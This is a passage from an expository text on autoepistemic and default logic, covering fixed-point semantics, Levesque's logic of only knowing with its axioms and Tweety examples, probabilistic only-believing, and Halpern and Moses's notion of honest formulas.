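All these repairs changed Moore's logic. Gottlob instead studied translating default logic into the original, and proved in *Translating Default Logic into Standard Autoepistemic Logic* (1995) that no *modular* translation exists. A modular translation converts each rule separately and leaves the facts unchanged, so adding a fact never requires retranslating the rules. Gottlob also constructed a non-modular translation that always works and takes only polynomial time.

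A modular translation breaks down for the two rules "from p, conclude q" and "from q, conclude p". Let T be any proposed translation of these rules that uses only the atoms p and q. We can test T by combining it with different facts.

1. If the fact is p, Reiter's agent believes both p and q. So {w1} must be an expansion of T together with p. This requires that, when W = {w1}, T is true at w1 and fails at w2. Otherwise w2, where p is also true, would have to belong to W.
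2. If the fact is q, the agent again believes both. By the same reasoning, T fails at w3 when W = {w1}.
3. Now let the only fact be p ∨ q. It rules out w4, and T still rules out w2 and w3 when W = {w1}. Only w1 remains, so {w1} is an expansion and the agent believes both p and q.

In the third case, Reiter's agent would believe neither, because it has derived only the disjunction and so can't apply either rule. No choice of T avoids the problem, because Moore's test compares a finished W with the premises and ignores the order in which the agent reached its beliefs. A nonmodular translation can avoid it by translating the rules differently depending on the facts.

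### Four kinds of fixed point

Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics*, traced the mismatch to Moore and Reiter's use of different kinds of fixed point. Their explanation starts from a revision step that takes a set of worlds W, determines what the agent believes in it, and replaces W with the set of all worlds in which the premises are true given those beliefs. Moore's expansions are the sets W that this step leaves unchanged.

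An agent could also try to build its beliefs by repeating the revision step, starting from the set of all worlds, where it has no opinions. This works for premises like Bα → γ, which have no negated beliefs on the left. Each revision can only remove worlds, and the process ends at the fixed point with the fewest beliefs. For Bp → p, it ends immediately, with the agent ignorant of whether p is true.

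Denials of belief can upset the process. With the manager's premise, ¬Bp → p, it alternates for ever between both worlds and the p world. It can also settle in the wrong place, as Denecker and colleagues show with three premises:

- p
- ¬Bp → q
- Bq → q

Suppose p is "the train is running" and q is "there is a replacement bus". The agent has been told that the train is running. It also holds that there is a bus if it does not believe the train is running, and that there is a bus if it believes there is one. It has no reason to believe there is a bus, so W should be {w1, w2}, where p is true in both worlds and q is true in only one.

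Naive revision gives a different result. In the starting state, all four worlds are open and the agent does not believe p. The second premise therefore applies, and together with p it leaves only w1, where both atoms are true. In the next round the agent believes p, so the second premise no longer gives it a reason to believe q. But it already believes q, and the third premise preserves that belief. The process stops at {w1}, where the agent is sure of a bus because it did not believe p at the start.

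#### Starting with nothing assumed

The error came from treating every world as possible at the outset, which made Bp false before the agent had considered its first premise. Denecker and colleagues instead leave each world undecided until there is a reason to call it possible or impossible. Bφ is true if φ is true in every world the agent has not ruled out, false if φ is false in some world it has found possible, and undecided otherwise.

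1. All four worlds are undecided, and so are Bp and Bq. The first premise is false in w3 and w4, so the agent rules them out. In w1 all three premises are true whatever it believes, so w1 is possible. In w2, where q is false, the second and third premises depend on what it believes, so w2 stays undecided.
2. The only worlds left are w1 and w2, and p is true in both, so Bp is true. The second premise is now true in w2. But the third is true in w2 only if Bq is false, and Bq is false only if w2 is possible. The agent is stuck.
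3. It breaks the deadlock by assuming ignorance. If w2 is possible, then Bq is false and all three premises are true in w2, so the assumption bears itself out. The agent accepts w2 and ends with W = {w1, w2}.

The agent believes p and is ignorant whether q, as it should be. Without the third premise, it would have reached the same result in the second step without an assumption.

The third step is also circular, since the agent's assumption that w2 is possible makes it possible. Denecker and colleagues accept this circularity because they hold that knowledge needs a justification and ignorance does not. That principle separates the four kinds of fixed point.

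Stopping after the second step gives the *Kripke–Kleene* fixed point. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (1998) introduced it in *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* as a model of an agent that begins with almost no answers to questions of the form "do I believe φ?" and gradually acquires them. They call the lack of such answers "meta-ignorance", which an agent in one of Moore's expansions never has. The fixed point may leave some questions open, but any answer it gives agrees with every expansion. It is also easier to compute than the expansions, if certain standard conjectures about computational complexity are right.

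Adding the assumption of ignorance gives the *well-founded* fixed point. Each set of premises has only one, because every order of steps leads to the same result. This fixed point may leave some worlds undecided.

A set of worlds W is a *stable extension* if the following process ends at W. The process starts with all the worlds and keeps removing those that the premises rule out. Throughout, it counts a condition ¬Bφ as met if the agent does not believe φ in W, and a condition Bφ as met only if φ is true in every world that remains.

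The proposal {w1} fails for the three premises about the train and the bus. The agent believes p in {w1}, so the second premise does not apply. The first premise removes w3 and w4. The third could remove w2 only if q were already true in every remaining world, but q is false in w2. The process therefore ends at {w1, w2}, which is not the proposal. The proposal {w1, w2} passes because the process also ends at {w1, w2} in that case.

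*Moore's expansions* are the fourth kind. The agent may assume both its knowledge and its ignorance from the start, provided that one revision returns the same W, so these expansions involve no construction.

The next table applies all four to premises from this section and the previous one. "Undecided" means the construction never determines whether the agent has the belief, whereas an ignorant agent definitely lacks it.

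| Premises | Kripke–Kleene | Moore's expansions | Stable extensions | Well-founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b → Bb | believes ¬b | believes ¬b | believes ¬b | believes ¬b |
| Bp → p | p undecided | two: ignorant whether p, or believes p | ignorant whether p | ignorant whether p |
| ¬Bp → p | p undecided | none | none | p undecided |
| ¬Bp → q, ¬Bq → p | p and q undecided | two: believes p only, or q only | the same two | p and q undecided |
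| p, ¬Bp → q, Bq → q | believes p, q undecided | two: believes p only, or both | believes p only | believes p only |

Moore's own example about his older brother comes out the same in every column, so it gives no help in choosing between them.

Default logic has the same four kinds of fixed point, and Denecker and colleagues proved that Konolige's translation preserves each of them. Reiter's extensions correspond to the stable extensions of the translated formulas. Moore's expansions correspond to the "weak extensions" of default rules, which Marek and Truszczyński defined in 1989. So Konolige's translation was correct, but he had compared Reiter's extensions with Moore's expansions, which are different kinds of fixed point. Gottlob's theorem still holds, because it is about translations whose results are interpreted using Moore's expansions.

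### Whose logic fits Moore's intuition

Denecker and colleagues go further and argue that Reiter formalized Moore's intuition better than Moore did. Their evidence is Moore's 1985 article, which describes McDermott and Doyle's treatment of birds as, in effect, a rule about theorems: if one can prove that something is a bird, and cannot prove that it is unable to fly, then it is a theorem that it can fly. Moore also explained that if rules depend only on what is a theorem, and never on what isn't, one can generate their consequences step by step without ever having to withdraw one.

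Bp → p is a rule of the second kind. Generating its consequences step by step never produces p, so Moore's account of such rules gives only one result, ignorance of whether p is true. His definition of an expansion, however, also allows belief in p. Stable extensions and the well-founded fixed point both agree with his account. Reiter had thus built in a preference for ignorance several years before Moore published a logic without one, but he presented his rules as a logic of defaults, which Moore considered a different subject.

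The argument is hard to resist on its own terms, but it supports Reiter less directly than its conclusion suggests. If B means "it is a theorem that", every formula either is a theorem or isn't, but a theory with two extensions, like the office assistant's, doesn't determine which formulas are theorems. Denecker and colleagues regard such theories with suspicion and consider the well-founded fixed point the most faithful to this reading. They defend Reiter's extensions because these agree with the well-founded fixed point whenever its construction settles every world, which they think is usually the case for sensible theories.

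Stable extensions can also fail to capture a good argument. Take again the pair Bp → p and ¬Bp → p. The agent either believes p or doesn't, and it can see that p is true in both cases. Moore's logic has exactly one expansion, in which the agent believes p, but there is no stable extension. If W is the p world, the second premise doesn't apply, and the first can't remove the ¬p world because the agent has not yet derived p. If W is both worlds, the second premise removes the ¬p world. Denecker and colleagues have a remedy that evaluates the premises under every W the construction has not yet excluded, but it makes reasoning harder to compute. They do not think it is worth the extra complexity, because they know of no realistic theory that needs this kind of argument by cases.

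### When a belief helps to make itself true

Moore also explained his logic in another way, as an account of an ideally rational agent with perfect introspection whose premises are all it has to go on. Denecker and colleagues accept that his expansions may suit this reading, since people sometimes do hold beliefs that support themselves. Their first example is a scientist's self-confidence:

- B(I can solve hard problems) → I am happy
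- I am happy → I am relaxed
- I am relaxed → I can solve hard problems

Together these premises imply Bp → p, where p stands for "I can solve hard problems". The scientist has two expansions, one in which she is confident and one in which she has no view of her abilities. Her confidence is supported only by itself, but it is correct if the premises are true. The placebo effect has the same structure. A patient who believes he is getting better becomes optimistic, and his optimism makes him better. On this view, the pill only moves him from one expansion to the other.

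Under Reiter's approach, only the unconfident scientist and the patient with no opinion remain. That seems too strict for these cases, because it excludes a stable state of mind that people reach. But the argument for Moore's expansions depends on what the premise means. A gambler who considers himself an excellent judge of horses may also accept Bp → p, where p is "the grey will win". His belief doesn't affect the race, and his confidence in his judgment gives him no reason to pick the grey. The formula is the same for the gambler and the patient, so a logic that depends only on formulas must allow self-supporting belief for both or for neither.

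Reading B as an agent's belief also permits states that Moore's logic rules out. Suppose the only premise is Bp, "I believe p". If B means "it is a theorem that", this theory is inconsistent, since it offers no way to prove p. If B describes an agent, Denecker and colleagues see no obvious argument against a state in which the agent believes only p and its consequences, and Halpern and Moses's logic of minimal knowledge accepts that state. Moore's logic does not. If W contains only the p world, Bp is true, so the premise also holds at the ¬p world, which must then be added back to W. If W contains both worlds, Bp is false, so no world satisfies the premise. Moore's logic therefore has an expansion in which the agent believes p when the premise is "if I believe p, then p is true", but no expansion when the premise is simply "I believe p".

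## Only knowing

The p-or-q agent of the first section believes p ∨ q and is ignorant about everything else. The formula B(p ∨ q) expresses only the belief, since it is also true of an agent that believes p, or q, or both. To conclude ¬Bp, one must also assume that the agent has no further information. In Moore's logic, this assumption is part of the definition of an expansion, and no formula of the logic expresses it.

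The belief logics of the time could yield nonmonotonic conclusions only by defining special properties of whole sets of sentences. In *All I Know* (1987), the computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to obtain some of the same conclusions through ordinary implication. He used the formula Op, which states that p is all the agent believes. His longer article, *All I know* (1990), gave the logic a set of axioms and connected it with Moore's expansions. The idea is usually called *only knowing*, although the underlying logic is K45, which allows false beliefs.

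### Inside and outside W

B concerns the worlds in W, which the agent's beliefs leave open. Levesque's second operator, N, concerns the worlds outside W, which those beliefs rule out. Nα is true at (W, w) if α is true at (W, w′) for every world w′ outside W.

N is easiest to understand with a negation after it. N¬p is true if p is false in every world outside W, so that W contains every world where p is true. The agent has then ruled out no way for p to be true, which means that it believes *at most* p. Bp means that it believes *at least* p. Only knowing combines the two:

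Oα = Bα ∧ N¬α.

Oα is true at W if W is exactly the set of worlds that satisfy α, meaning that α is true at every world in W and false at every world outside it.

The table tests four epistemic states against the formula p. As before, p and q are both true in w1, only p is true in w2, only q in w3, and neither in w4.

| W | What the agent believes | Bp | N¬p | Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {w1, w2} | p | true | true | **true** |
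| {w1} | p and q | true | false | false |
| {w1, w2, w3} | p ∨ q | false | true | false |
| {w1, w3} | q | false | false | false |

The agent in the second row believes too much, since it has ruled out w2, where p is true, and the agent in the third row believes too little.

The set of worlds where an objective formula is true doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so exactly one W satisfies Op. That W determines everything the agent does and doesn't believe. Op therefore implies Bp, as well as ¬Bq and ¬B¬q, neither of which follows from Bp. In general, if φ and ψ are objective, Oφ implies Bψ when φ entails ψ and implies ¬Bψ when it doesn't.

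If α contains B, the definition still evaluates α at the worlds outside W, but it keeps W fixed. The truth of Bp at a world the agent has ruled out therefore depends on what the agent believes in W, not on what it would believe if that world were actual.

### The axioms

Halpern and Lakemeyer use a slightly altered form of Levesque's axioms for the propositional logic. A subjective formula may now contain N as well as B, provided every atom is within the scope of one of them.

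- **A1.** Every axiom of propositional logic.
- **A2.** B(α → β) → (Bα → Bβ).
- **A3.** N(α → β) → (Nα → Nβ).
- **A4.** σ → (Bσ ∧ Nσ), for every subjective formula σ.
- **A5.** Nα → ¬Bα, if α is objective and ¬α is consistent.

There are two rules: from α and α → β infer β, and from a provable α infer both Bα and Nα.

A4 implies both positive and negative introspection, since Bφ and ¬Bφ are subjective formulas. It also extends them to the worlds outside W. If the agent does not believe p, then ¬Bp is true in every world, whether or not the agent considers that world possible, because W is the same at every world. Oα is also subjective, so A4 gives Oα → BOα, which means that if α is all an agent knows, the agent believes that α is all it knows.

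A5 rests on the fact that every world is either inside W or outside it. If p can be false, then it is false in some world. Bp is false if that world is inside W, and Np is false if it is outside, so Np and Bp cannot both be true.

Axiom A5 makes it possible to prove that the agent does not believe something. In K45, premises of the form Bα never imply a sentence of the form ¬Bφ, because all such premises are true when W is empty and the agent believes everything. But N¬p is false when W is empty, since every world then lies outside W and p is true in some of them. With N¬p as a further premise, A5 can be used to derive ¬Bφ.

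McDermott and Doyle's rule for their operator M also depended on a consistency test, but they tested a formula against the whole theory, so a new premise could reverse the result. The test in A5 applies only to ¬α, so other assumptions cannot change its result.

The older-brother argument shows how the axioms are used. Its premise α is p → Bp, meaning "if I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one".

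1. By the definition of O, Oα implies both Bα and N¬α.
2. The formula ¬α is equivalent to p ∧ ¬Bp, which implies p. So N¬α implies Np, by A3 and the rule for N.
3. Np implies ¬Bp, by A5, since ¬p is consistent.
4. Steps 1 to 3 give Oα → ¬Bp.
5. ¬Bp implies B¬Bp, by A4.
6. The formulas p → Bp and ¬Bp together imply ¬p. So Bα and B¬Bp imply B¬p, by A2.
7. Therefore Oα → B¬p.

Moore obtained the premise ¬Bp by inspecting his beliefs. Here step 4 proves it, and the assumption Oα replaces the inspection. Halpern and Lakemeyer give essentially this proof for an agent who has a secret and assumes that somebody else does not know it unless he believes that they do.

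#### How much the axioms prove

Levesque proved that the axioms are complete if the language has infinitely many atoms, meaning that every valid formula has a proof. With finitely many atoms, everything the axioms prove is still valid, but some valid formulas have no proof. Halpern and Lakemeyer's example is a language whose only atom is p, where ¬B¬p → N¬p is valid. If the agent does not believe ¬p, then W contains a world where p is true. There is only one such world, so p is false in every world outside W. The axioms cannot prove this formula because they allow for other atoms, and hence for other worlds where p is true.

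Halpern and Lakemeyer repair the finite case with an axiom that replaces N by a list of things the agent does not believe. With atoms p and q, Op becomes

Bp ∧ ¬B¬(p ∧ q) ∧ ¬B¬(p ∧ ¬q).

If p and q are the only atoms, Op means that the agent believes p and rules out neither the world where q is also true nor the one where q is false. O can therefore be defined using B when there are finitely many atoms, but the definition grows quickly because each new atom doubles the number of worlds it must cover. With infinitely many atoms, no formula in B alone is equivalent to Op, since any such formula contains only some of the atoms and leaves the agent free to have beliefs about the others.

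They also noticed that the axioms allow the worlds used for B and the worlds used for N to overlap. A5 requires only that the two sets together include every world. This does not affect only knowing, because if Oα is true, α is true in all the worlds used for B and false in all those used for N, so no world can belong to both.

### Tweety, with two atoms

Let the atoms be "bird" (Tweety is a bird) and "flies" (Tweety flies). Then w1 is the world where Tweety is a bird that flies, w2 the one where Tweety is a bird that doesn't, and w3 and w4 are the corresponding worlds where Tweety is not a bird. The agent's premise is

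α = bird ∧ (¬B¬flies → flies),

The sentence α is "Tweety is a bird, and flies unless I believe that it does not". To find the sets W that satisfy Oα, we can sort the sixteen candidates by whether the agent believes ¬flies. It does in the four that contain neither w1 nor w3, the worlds where Tweety flies. We then do the same for α ∧ ¬flies.

| All the agent believes | B¬flies | Worlds where that formula is true | Only knowing holds at |
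|---|---|---|---|
| α | false | w1 | **{w1}** |
| α | true | w1, w2 | none |
| α ∧ ¬flies | false | none | none |
| α ∧ ¬flies | true | w2 | **{w2}** |

In the first row, the agent does not believe that Tweety can't fly, so the second half of α reduces to "flies" and only w1 remains. The agent does not believe ¬flies in {w1}, so this case is consistent. In the second row, the agent is assumed to believe ¬flies, so the default does not apply and both w1 and w2 remain. But Tweety flies in w1, so the agent would not believe ¬flies, which contradicts the assumption. Oα therefore implies that the agent believes that Tweety flies.

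The third row fails because no world satisfies the formula, so W would have to be empty, and an agent with an empty W believes everything, including ¬flies. Only {w2} remains, so O(α ∧ ¬flies) implies that the agent believes that Tweety does not fly and no longer holds the earlier belief.

### Why the logic stays monotonic

The agent has changed its mind, but Oα → B flies and O(α ∧ ¬flies) → B¬flies are both still valid. Each is true at every W and every w, so no additional premise can make either false.

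One can test this by adding ¬flies as a premise alongside Oα. The two are consistent, and together they still imply that the agent believes that Tweety flies. They describe an agent with W = {w1} when the actual world is w2. The new premise makes the agent's belief false but does not change what the agent believes.

For the agent to learn ¬flies, the formula has to go inside the scope of O, which replaces the original premise instead of adding to it. B(α ∧ β) implies Bα, but O(α ∧ β) does not imply Oα. Similarly, "the only guests are Ann and Ben" does not imply "the only guest is Ann", and this does not make ordinary logic nonmonotonic. In the Tweety example, the two O-formulas contradict each other, since one requires W = {w1} and the other W = {w2}. As Halpern and Lakemeyer put it, the nonmonotonicity of the agent's beliefs is hidden within O.

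With only knowing, a conclusion drawn from ignorance has an ordinary proof that anyone can check line by line. But α has to contain everything the agent believes, and a proof about one α no longer applies once the agent learns more. Requiring a complete α is reasonable for a knowledge base, a program's stored collection of sentences, because the conjunction of the sentences can serve as α, but the requirement is hard to meet for people. Halpern and Lakemeyer doubt that one agent could have a statement this complete of what another believes, and think it more sensible to reason about all that an agent knows on a particular subject, such as Tweety. Lakemeyer had developed a logic of this kind in 1993.

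### Only knowing and stable expansions

Levesque proved that Oα is true at W exactly when the agent's beliefs in W form a stable expansion of α. The proof is short when there are finitely many atoms. By Moore's condition, stated in terms of worlds in the second section, W is an expansion if it equals the set of worlds w at which every premise is true at (W, w). By the definition of O, Oα is true at W if W equals the set of worlds w at which α is true at (W, w). These conditions are the same when α is the conjunction of the premises.

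Having infinitely many atoms causes a small complication. Suppose W contains every world but one. A formula mentions only finitely many atoms, and some other world in W agrees with the missing one on all of them, so the agent believes exactly what it would believe if W contained every world. But to only know a tautology, an agent must have ruled out no worlds, and this agent has ruled out one. Levesque therefore considered only *maximal* sets, to which one cannot add a world without changing what the agent believes. Halpern and Lakemeyer showed that this restriction doesn't affect which formulas are valid, but the theorem about expansions depends on it.

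The theorem turns facts about expansions into formulas. The office assistant's premises, ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p, have two expansions, so

O((¬Bp → q) ∧ (¬Bq → p)) ↔ (Op ∨ Oq)

is valid. What O implies about belief is thus the skeptical answer, the beliefs common to all expansions. For the restaurant manager's premise there is no expansion and so ¬O(¬Bp → p) is valid. What she believes cannot amount to exactly that premise, a kind of failure that the next section examines.

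Self-supporting beliefs also return. O(Bp → p) is true when W is the set of all worlds where p holds, so an agent can "only know" this conditional and still believe p. "Only" is therefore less restrictive when α mentions belief than when α is objective. Denecker and colleagues consider "this is all I know" a vague intuition that logicians can make precise in several ways. Levesque's O formalizes Moore's version, including its faults.

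### Knowing that and knowing who

Levesque also wanted a logic that could handle statements about "some" and "every" individual. He wanted to avoid the restriction in Marek's extension of Moore's logic, where knowing that somebody did something required knowing who. His semantics uses a fixed, infinite set of *standard names*, each of which refers to the same individual in every world.

Lakemeyer (2013), in the slides *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing*, gives an example about George's father. If all I know is that George's father is a teacher, then I know that someone is a teacher, but I don't know who the teacher is. Let T(x) mean that x is a teacher. In one world in W, George's father is Bill, who teaches. In another he is Carl, who also teaches, and Bill is a plumber. Some individual or other is a teacher in every world of W, so the agent believes ∃x T(x), "there is a teacher". But no single individual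 is a teacher in all of them, so the agent does not believe T(n) for any name n. The difference lies in the order of two symbols:

- B∃x T(x): the agent believes that someone is a teacher.
- ∃x BT(x): there is someone whom the agent believes to be a teacher.

The agent in the example satisfies only the first formula, while an agent that knows *who* the teacher is satisfies both. The example depends on "all", as Lakemeyer points out, because an agent that knows George's father is a teacher may also know that he is Bill.

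The agent is aware of the gap in its knowledge. Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2016), in *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains*, give a valid formula that expresses this, here with teachers in place of their abstract predicate:

O(T(bill) ∨ T(carl)) → B∃x(T(x) ∧ ¬BT(x)).

If all I know is that Bill or Carl is a teacher, I believe that there is a teacher whom I do not believe to be one. In any world of W where Bill teaches, he is such a person, because W also contains worlds where he does not. The same goes for Carl. Belle and colleagues see a practical use in this, since an agent that can represent what it doesn't know can try to find out, for instance by asking.

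Quantifiers also allow one default to cover all birds. Feng and Lakemeyer (2024), in *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing*, write it as

∀x(Bird(x) ∧ ¬B¬Fly(x) → Fly(x)).

Suppose all an agent knows is that Tweety and Opus are birds, that Opus doesn't fly, and that each bird flies unless the agent believes that particular bird doesn't. The agent then believes that Tweety flies and Opus doesn't, because the exception for Opus doesn't affect other birds.

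The combination gives unreasonable results when the agent knows that there is an exception but not which bird it is. If we replace the fact about Opus with ∃x(Bird(x) ∧ ¬Fly(x)), "some bird does not fly", the agent must believe of some particular individual that it does not fly. Otherwise the default would make every bird fly in every world of W, which contradicts the new fact. One such belief is enough to satisfy the new fact, and the default then makes all the other birds fly. This can be any individual, so there is one acceptable W for Tweety, another for Opus, and another for each remaining name. In all of them the agent claims to know *which* bird is flightless without any evidence, whereas a reasonable agent would still not know. In the W for Tweety, the agent also no longer believes that Tweety flies. This follows from the definition of O, and by Levesque's theorem expansions have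 the same problem.

### Incomplete axioms and a wider family

Adding quantifiers caused problems for Levesque's axioms but not for his semantics. Applying A5 requires establishing that ¬α is consistent, which a program can always check in propositional logic but not in first-order logic, the logic with quantifiers. Levesque's first-order axioms are therefore not *recursive*, meaning that no program can always tell whether a given formula is one of them. Even with these axioms, some valid formulas have no proof, as Halpern and Lakemeyer showed in *Levesque's axiomatization of only knowing is incomplete* (1995). *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (Belle and Lakemeyer, 2010) reports that no recursive set of axioms is complete. The definition of O in terms of worlds still determines which conclusions follow, but no proof system can derive all of them.

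Ten years after the incompleteness result, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2005) extended only knowing from Moore's logic to Reiter's default logic and an intermediate proposal by Konolige, which rejects an expansion if another stable set containing the premises has fewer objective beliefs. Defaults have the same form under all three readings, and the logic is still monotonic. The disagreement about groundedness thus becomes one about which reading of "all I know" to apply to a formula. Someone who objects to O(Bp → p) allowing a belief in p can adopt a stricter reading and keep the rest of the method.

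Extending only knowing to several agents proved harder, because an agent's ignorance then extends to what the others believe. Work on this continues. *Probabilistic Multi-agent Only-believing* limits the claim "this is all I believe" to a chosen depth of beliefs about beliefs. *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge (Extended Version)* (2023) combines only knowing with common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

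### Degrees of belief

In all these logics the agent believes p, believes ¬p or is ignorant whether p. An agent that considers rain almost certain and one that has no information about the weather both count as ignorant. Belle and colleagues add degrees by replacing the set of worlds W with a set of probability distributions. Each distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the worlds, and the probability of a formula is the weight of the worlds where it is true. Then

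- B(α : r) is true if every distribution in the set gives α the probability r.
- O(α : r) is true if the set contains exactly those distributions that give α the probability r.

O can also take several formulas, each with its own probability. Full belief, Bα, is the case r = 1, and Oα likewise means O(α : 1). This logic contains the earlier one, since a set of worlds W corresponds to the set of all distributions that put all their weight on worlds in W.

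An agent can now be unsure whether q is true in two ways. If all it believes is that p is true and q has probability 0.5, every distribution in its epistemic state gives q probability 0.5, so it has a definite degree of belief in q. If all it believes is p, the distributions agree on p but give q every probability from 0 to 1, so it has no definite degree of belief in q.

| All the agent believes | Probability of q across its distributions |
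|---|---|
| p ∧ q | 1 |
| p, and q with probability 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p ∨ q, and p with probability 0.7 | anything from 0.3 to 1 |
| p | anything from 0 to 1 |

In the third row, worlds where p is false have a total weight of 0.3. Because p ∨ q is certain, q is true in every such world with nonzero weight. Worlds where p is true have the remaining 0.7, and nothing determines how that weight is divided between worlds where q is true and worlds where q is false.

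Feng and Lakemeyer illustrate the last row with a coin and a die. If all I know is that the coin is fair, there is no number r such that I believe to degree r that the die is fair. A rule that spreads probability evenly over unknown cases would give 0.5, and so would treat having no information about the die like having exactly balanced evidence.

An agent that only knows p ∨ q does not believe ¬p. But Belle and colleagues show that it doesn't follow that the agent gives p a positive probability, because one of its distributions assigns probability 1 to the world where q is true and p is false. The agent leaves p open only in the sense that some distribution gives p a positive probability.

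This logic can give positive weight to only countably many worlds, so it cannot represent some ordinary beliefs. For example, if an agent considers an infinite series of coin tosses fair and independent, each complete sequence of results has probability zero, and weights on single worlds cannot represent its view. *A Logic of Only-Believing over Arbitrary Probability Distributions* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) handles such cases by assigning probabilities to sets of worlds instead. *Reasoning About Probabilities in Unbounded First-Order Dynamical Domains* (Belle and Lakemeyer, 2017) had earlier tracked how a knowledge base's beliefs change through actions with unreliable effects.

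The agent remains certain about its own beliefs when they come in degrees. If it believes α to degree r, it is certain that it does. If it has no such degree of belief, it is certain of that too, as long as the weights in its distributions add up properly. The agent that only knows p thus believes, with probability 1, that it has no degree of belief in q. Feng and Lakemeyer give this as a reason for using a set of distributions. With a single distribution, every formula would have some probability r, and the agent would always know what r was. It could be unsure whether the die was fair, but it would always assign a probability to the die being fair.

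## Which statements can be all that an agent knows

In 1984, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses asked what an agent knows and does not know if it is told φ and nothing else. If φ is objective, then in both their account and Levesque's, W contains exactly the worlds where φ is true. The accounts differ when φ mentions the agent's own knowledge, and under each of them some consistent formulas cannot be all that an agent knows.

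Halpern and Moses used S5, the usual logic of knowledge, while Levesque used K45. In *Reasoning About Only Knowing with Many Agents*, Halpern (1993) showed that this difference doesn't matter for a single agent, because the Halpern–Moses notion stays the same under K45 or KD45. Their account depends only on which worlds are in W, not on whether the actual world is one of them. B can therefore stand for knowledge here too, provided W is nonempty.

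### Least knowledge

The more worlds W contains, the less the agent knows about the world. To find the state of an agent that has heard only φ, Halpern and Moses in effect collect every W in which the agent believes φ and look for one that contains all the others. The statement φ is *honest* exactly when such a W exists, and that W is the state of least knowledge.

A simple test is to merge all the collected sets into one. If the agent still believes φ in the merged set, that set is the state of least knowledge. Otherwise, no such state exists.

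The formula Bp ∨ Bq, "I know p or I know q", fails the test. It is true when W = {w1, w2}, where the agent knows p but not whether q is true, and when W = {w1, w3}, where it knows q but not whether p is true. Neither set contains the other, and adding a world to either makes the formula false. Their union is {w1, w2, w3}, the state of the p-or-q agent, which knows neither p nor q.

The word "honest" makes sense if we imagine the agent saying the formula aloud. An agent with perfect introspection that knows p or knows q also knows which of them it knows, so it is holding something back if it claims "I know p or I know q" is all it knows. A director who says only "I know whether the company is for sale" must also know the answer, so Bp ∨ B¬p is not honest either.

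Halpern and Moses gave several equivalent characterisations of honesty. In one, a formula φ is honest if, among the consistent stable sets that contain it, there is one whose objective formulas belong to all the others. The comparison has to ignore subjective formulas because no consistent stable set properly contains another. Moyzes later examined these characterisations for agents with weaker introspection in *Variants of Stalnaker Stable Belief Sets*.

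Honesty also shows up in what Bφ implies. Suppose Bφ is consistent and implies a disjunction

Bα₁ ∨ Bα₂ ∨ ... ∨ Bαₙ,

where each α is objective. If φ is honest, Bφ must already imply one of the disjuncts. The disjunction is true in the state of least knowledge, so the agent believes some αᵢ there. Every other state in which it believes φ is a subset of that one, so the agent believes αᵢ in those states too.

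The converse also holds, at least with finitely many atoms. If φ has several largest states, each has an objective formula that is true in exactly its worlds. In every state that fits φ, the agent believes at least one of these formulas, but it does not believe the same one in all those states. For Bp ∨ Bq, the two formulas are p and q.

Finally, a procedure decides whether the agent knows ψ. If ψ is objective, the agent knows it when Bφ implies Bψ. If ψ contains B, the procedure first decides whether the agent knows each formula inside a B, adds those answers to Bφ, and checks whether Bψ follows. When φ is honest, this gives exactly the beliefs in the state of least knowledge. When φ is Bp ∨ Bq, the procedure answers no for both p and q, so the agent should believe ¬Bp and ¬Bq, which together contradict φ.

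With weaker introspection, the account is somewhat less simple, though Moyzes considers it more realistic. *Honesty in partial logic* (1996) roughly defines an honest formula as one with a minimal stable expansion, and attributes the remaining difficulty to choosing the ordering, which specifies when one state contains less knowledge than another. With one agent and ordinary worlds, comparing the sets W is enough to determine this.

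### Three formulas under both accounts

Levesque's Oφ is true when W is exactly the set of worlds where φ is true, given what the agent believes in W. The table compares the two accounts for a language with only the atoms p and q.

| φ | Largest W in which the agent believes φ | W at which Oφ is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bp → p | all four worlds | all four worlds, and also {w1, w2} |
| Bp | {w1, w2} | none |
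| Bp ∨ Bq | {w1, w2} and {w1, w3} | none |

Every agent with a non-empty W believes Bp → p, so all fifteen non-empty sets qualify for the middle column. The largest is the set of all worlds, where the agent is ignorant about p and q. The two states in the last column are the formula's two expansions. In the second, the agent's only basis for believing p is that it believes p. Halpern and Moses exclude that state because the agent could believe the formula while knowing less.

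An agent believes Bp when p is true at every world in W. The sets {w1}, {w2} and {w1, w2} meet this condition, and {w1, w2} is the largest, so Bp is honest. An agent told only "you know p" is therefore in the same state as one told p. But O(Bp) is never true, because the premise Bp has no expansion.

O(Bp ∨ Bq) is never true either. A subjective formula is true in every world or in none, so W would have to contain all four worlds if Bp ∨ Bq is true and be empty if it is false. But the agent believes neither p nor q when W contains all four worlds, and believes both when W is empty. In general, a consistent subjective formula can be all that an agent knows, in Levesque's sense, only if it is true of an agent that has ruled out no worlds. ¬Bp meets this condition, and Halpern and Moses also accept it, since the set of all worlds is its state of least knowledge.

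The disagreement comes from what φ represents. For Halpern and Moses, φ is a true description of the agent's knowledge, such as a report the agent gives someone else. The listener looks for the least knowledgeable state that fits the report, and doesn't ask why the agent believes anything. For Levesque, φ is the agent's stock of information, and W has to follow from it. A colleague who says "I know that the meeting is at three" tells us that she knows the time. But if a program's only stored sentence is "I believe that the meeting is at three", it has no information about the meeting that could make the sentence true.

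Reading φ as a report doesn't work for the premises that autoepistemic logic was meant to handle. Moore's premise about his older brother, b → Bb, is not honest. The agent can believe it by believing b or by believing ¬b, and each option gives a different largest state. Merging the two states leaves the agent undecided, which makes b → Bb false in the world where he has a brother. Comparing amounts of knowledge gives no reason to prefer ¬b. Moore concludes ¬b because the premise can support only ¬b. The rule that Tweety flies unless the agent believes otherwise is not honest for the same reason.

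The restaurant manager's premise, ¬Bp → p, has no expansion, so it cannot be all she knows in Levesque's sense. It is honest, however, because she believes p in every non-empty W in which she believes the premise, and {w1, w2} is the largest such W. Under the Halpern–Moses account she expects the inspector, but only because the premise rules out every state in which she doesn't. That account is therefore better suited to interpreting what an agent says about itself than to working out what its rules justify.

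### Predicting someone else's conclusions

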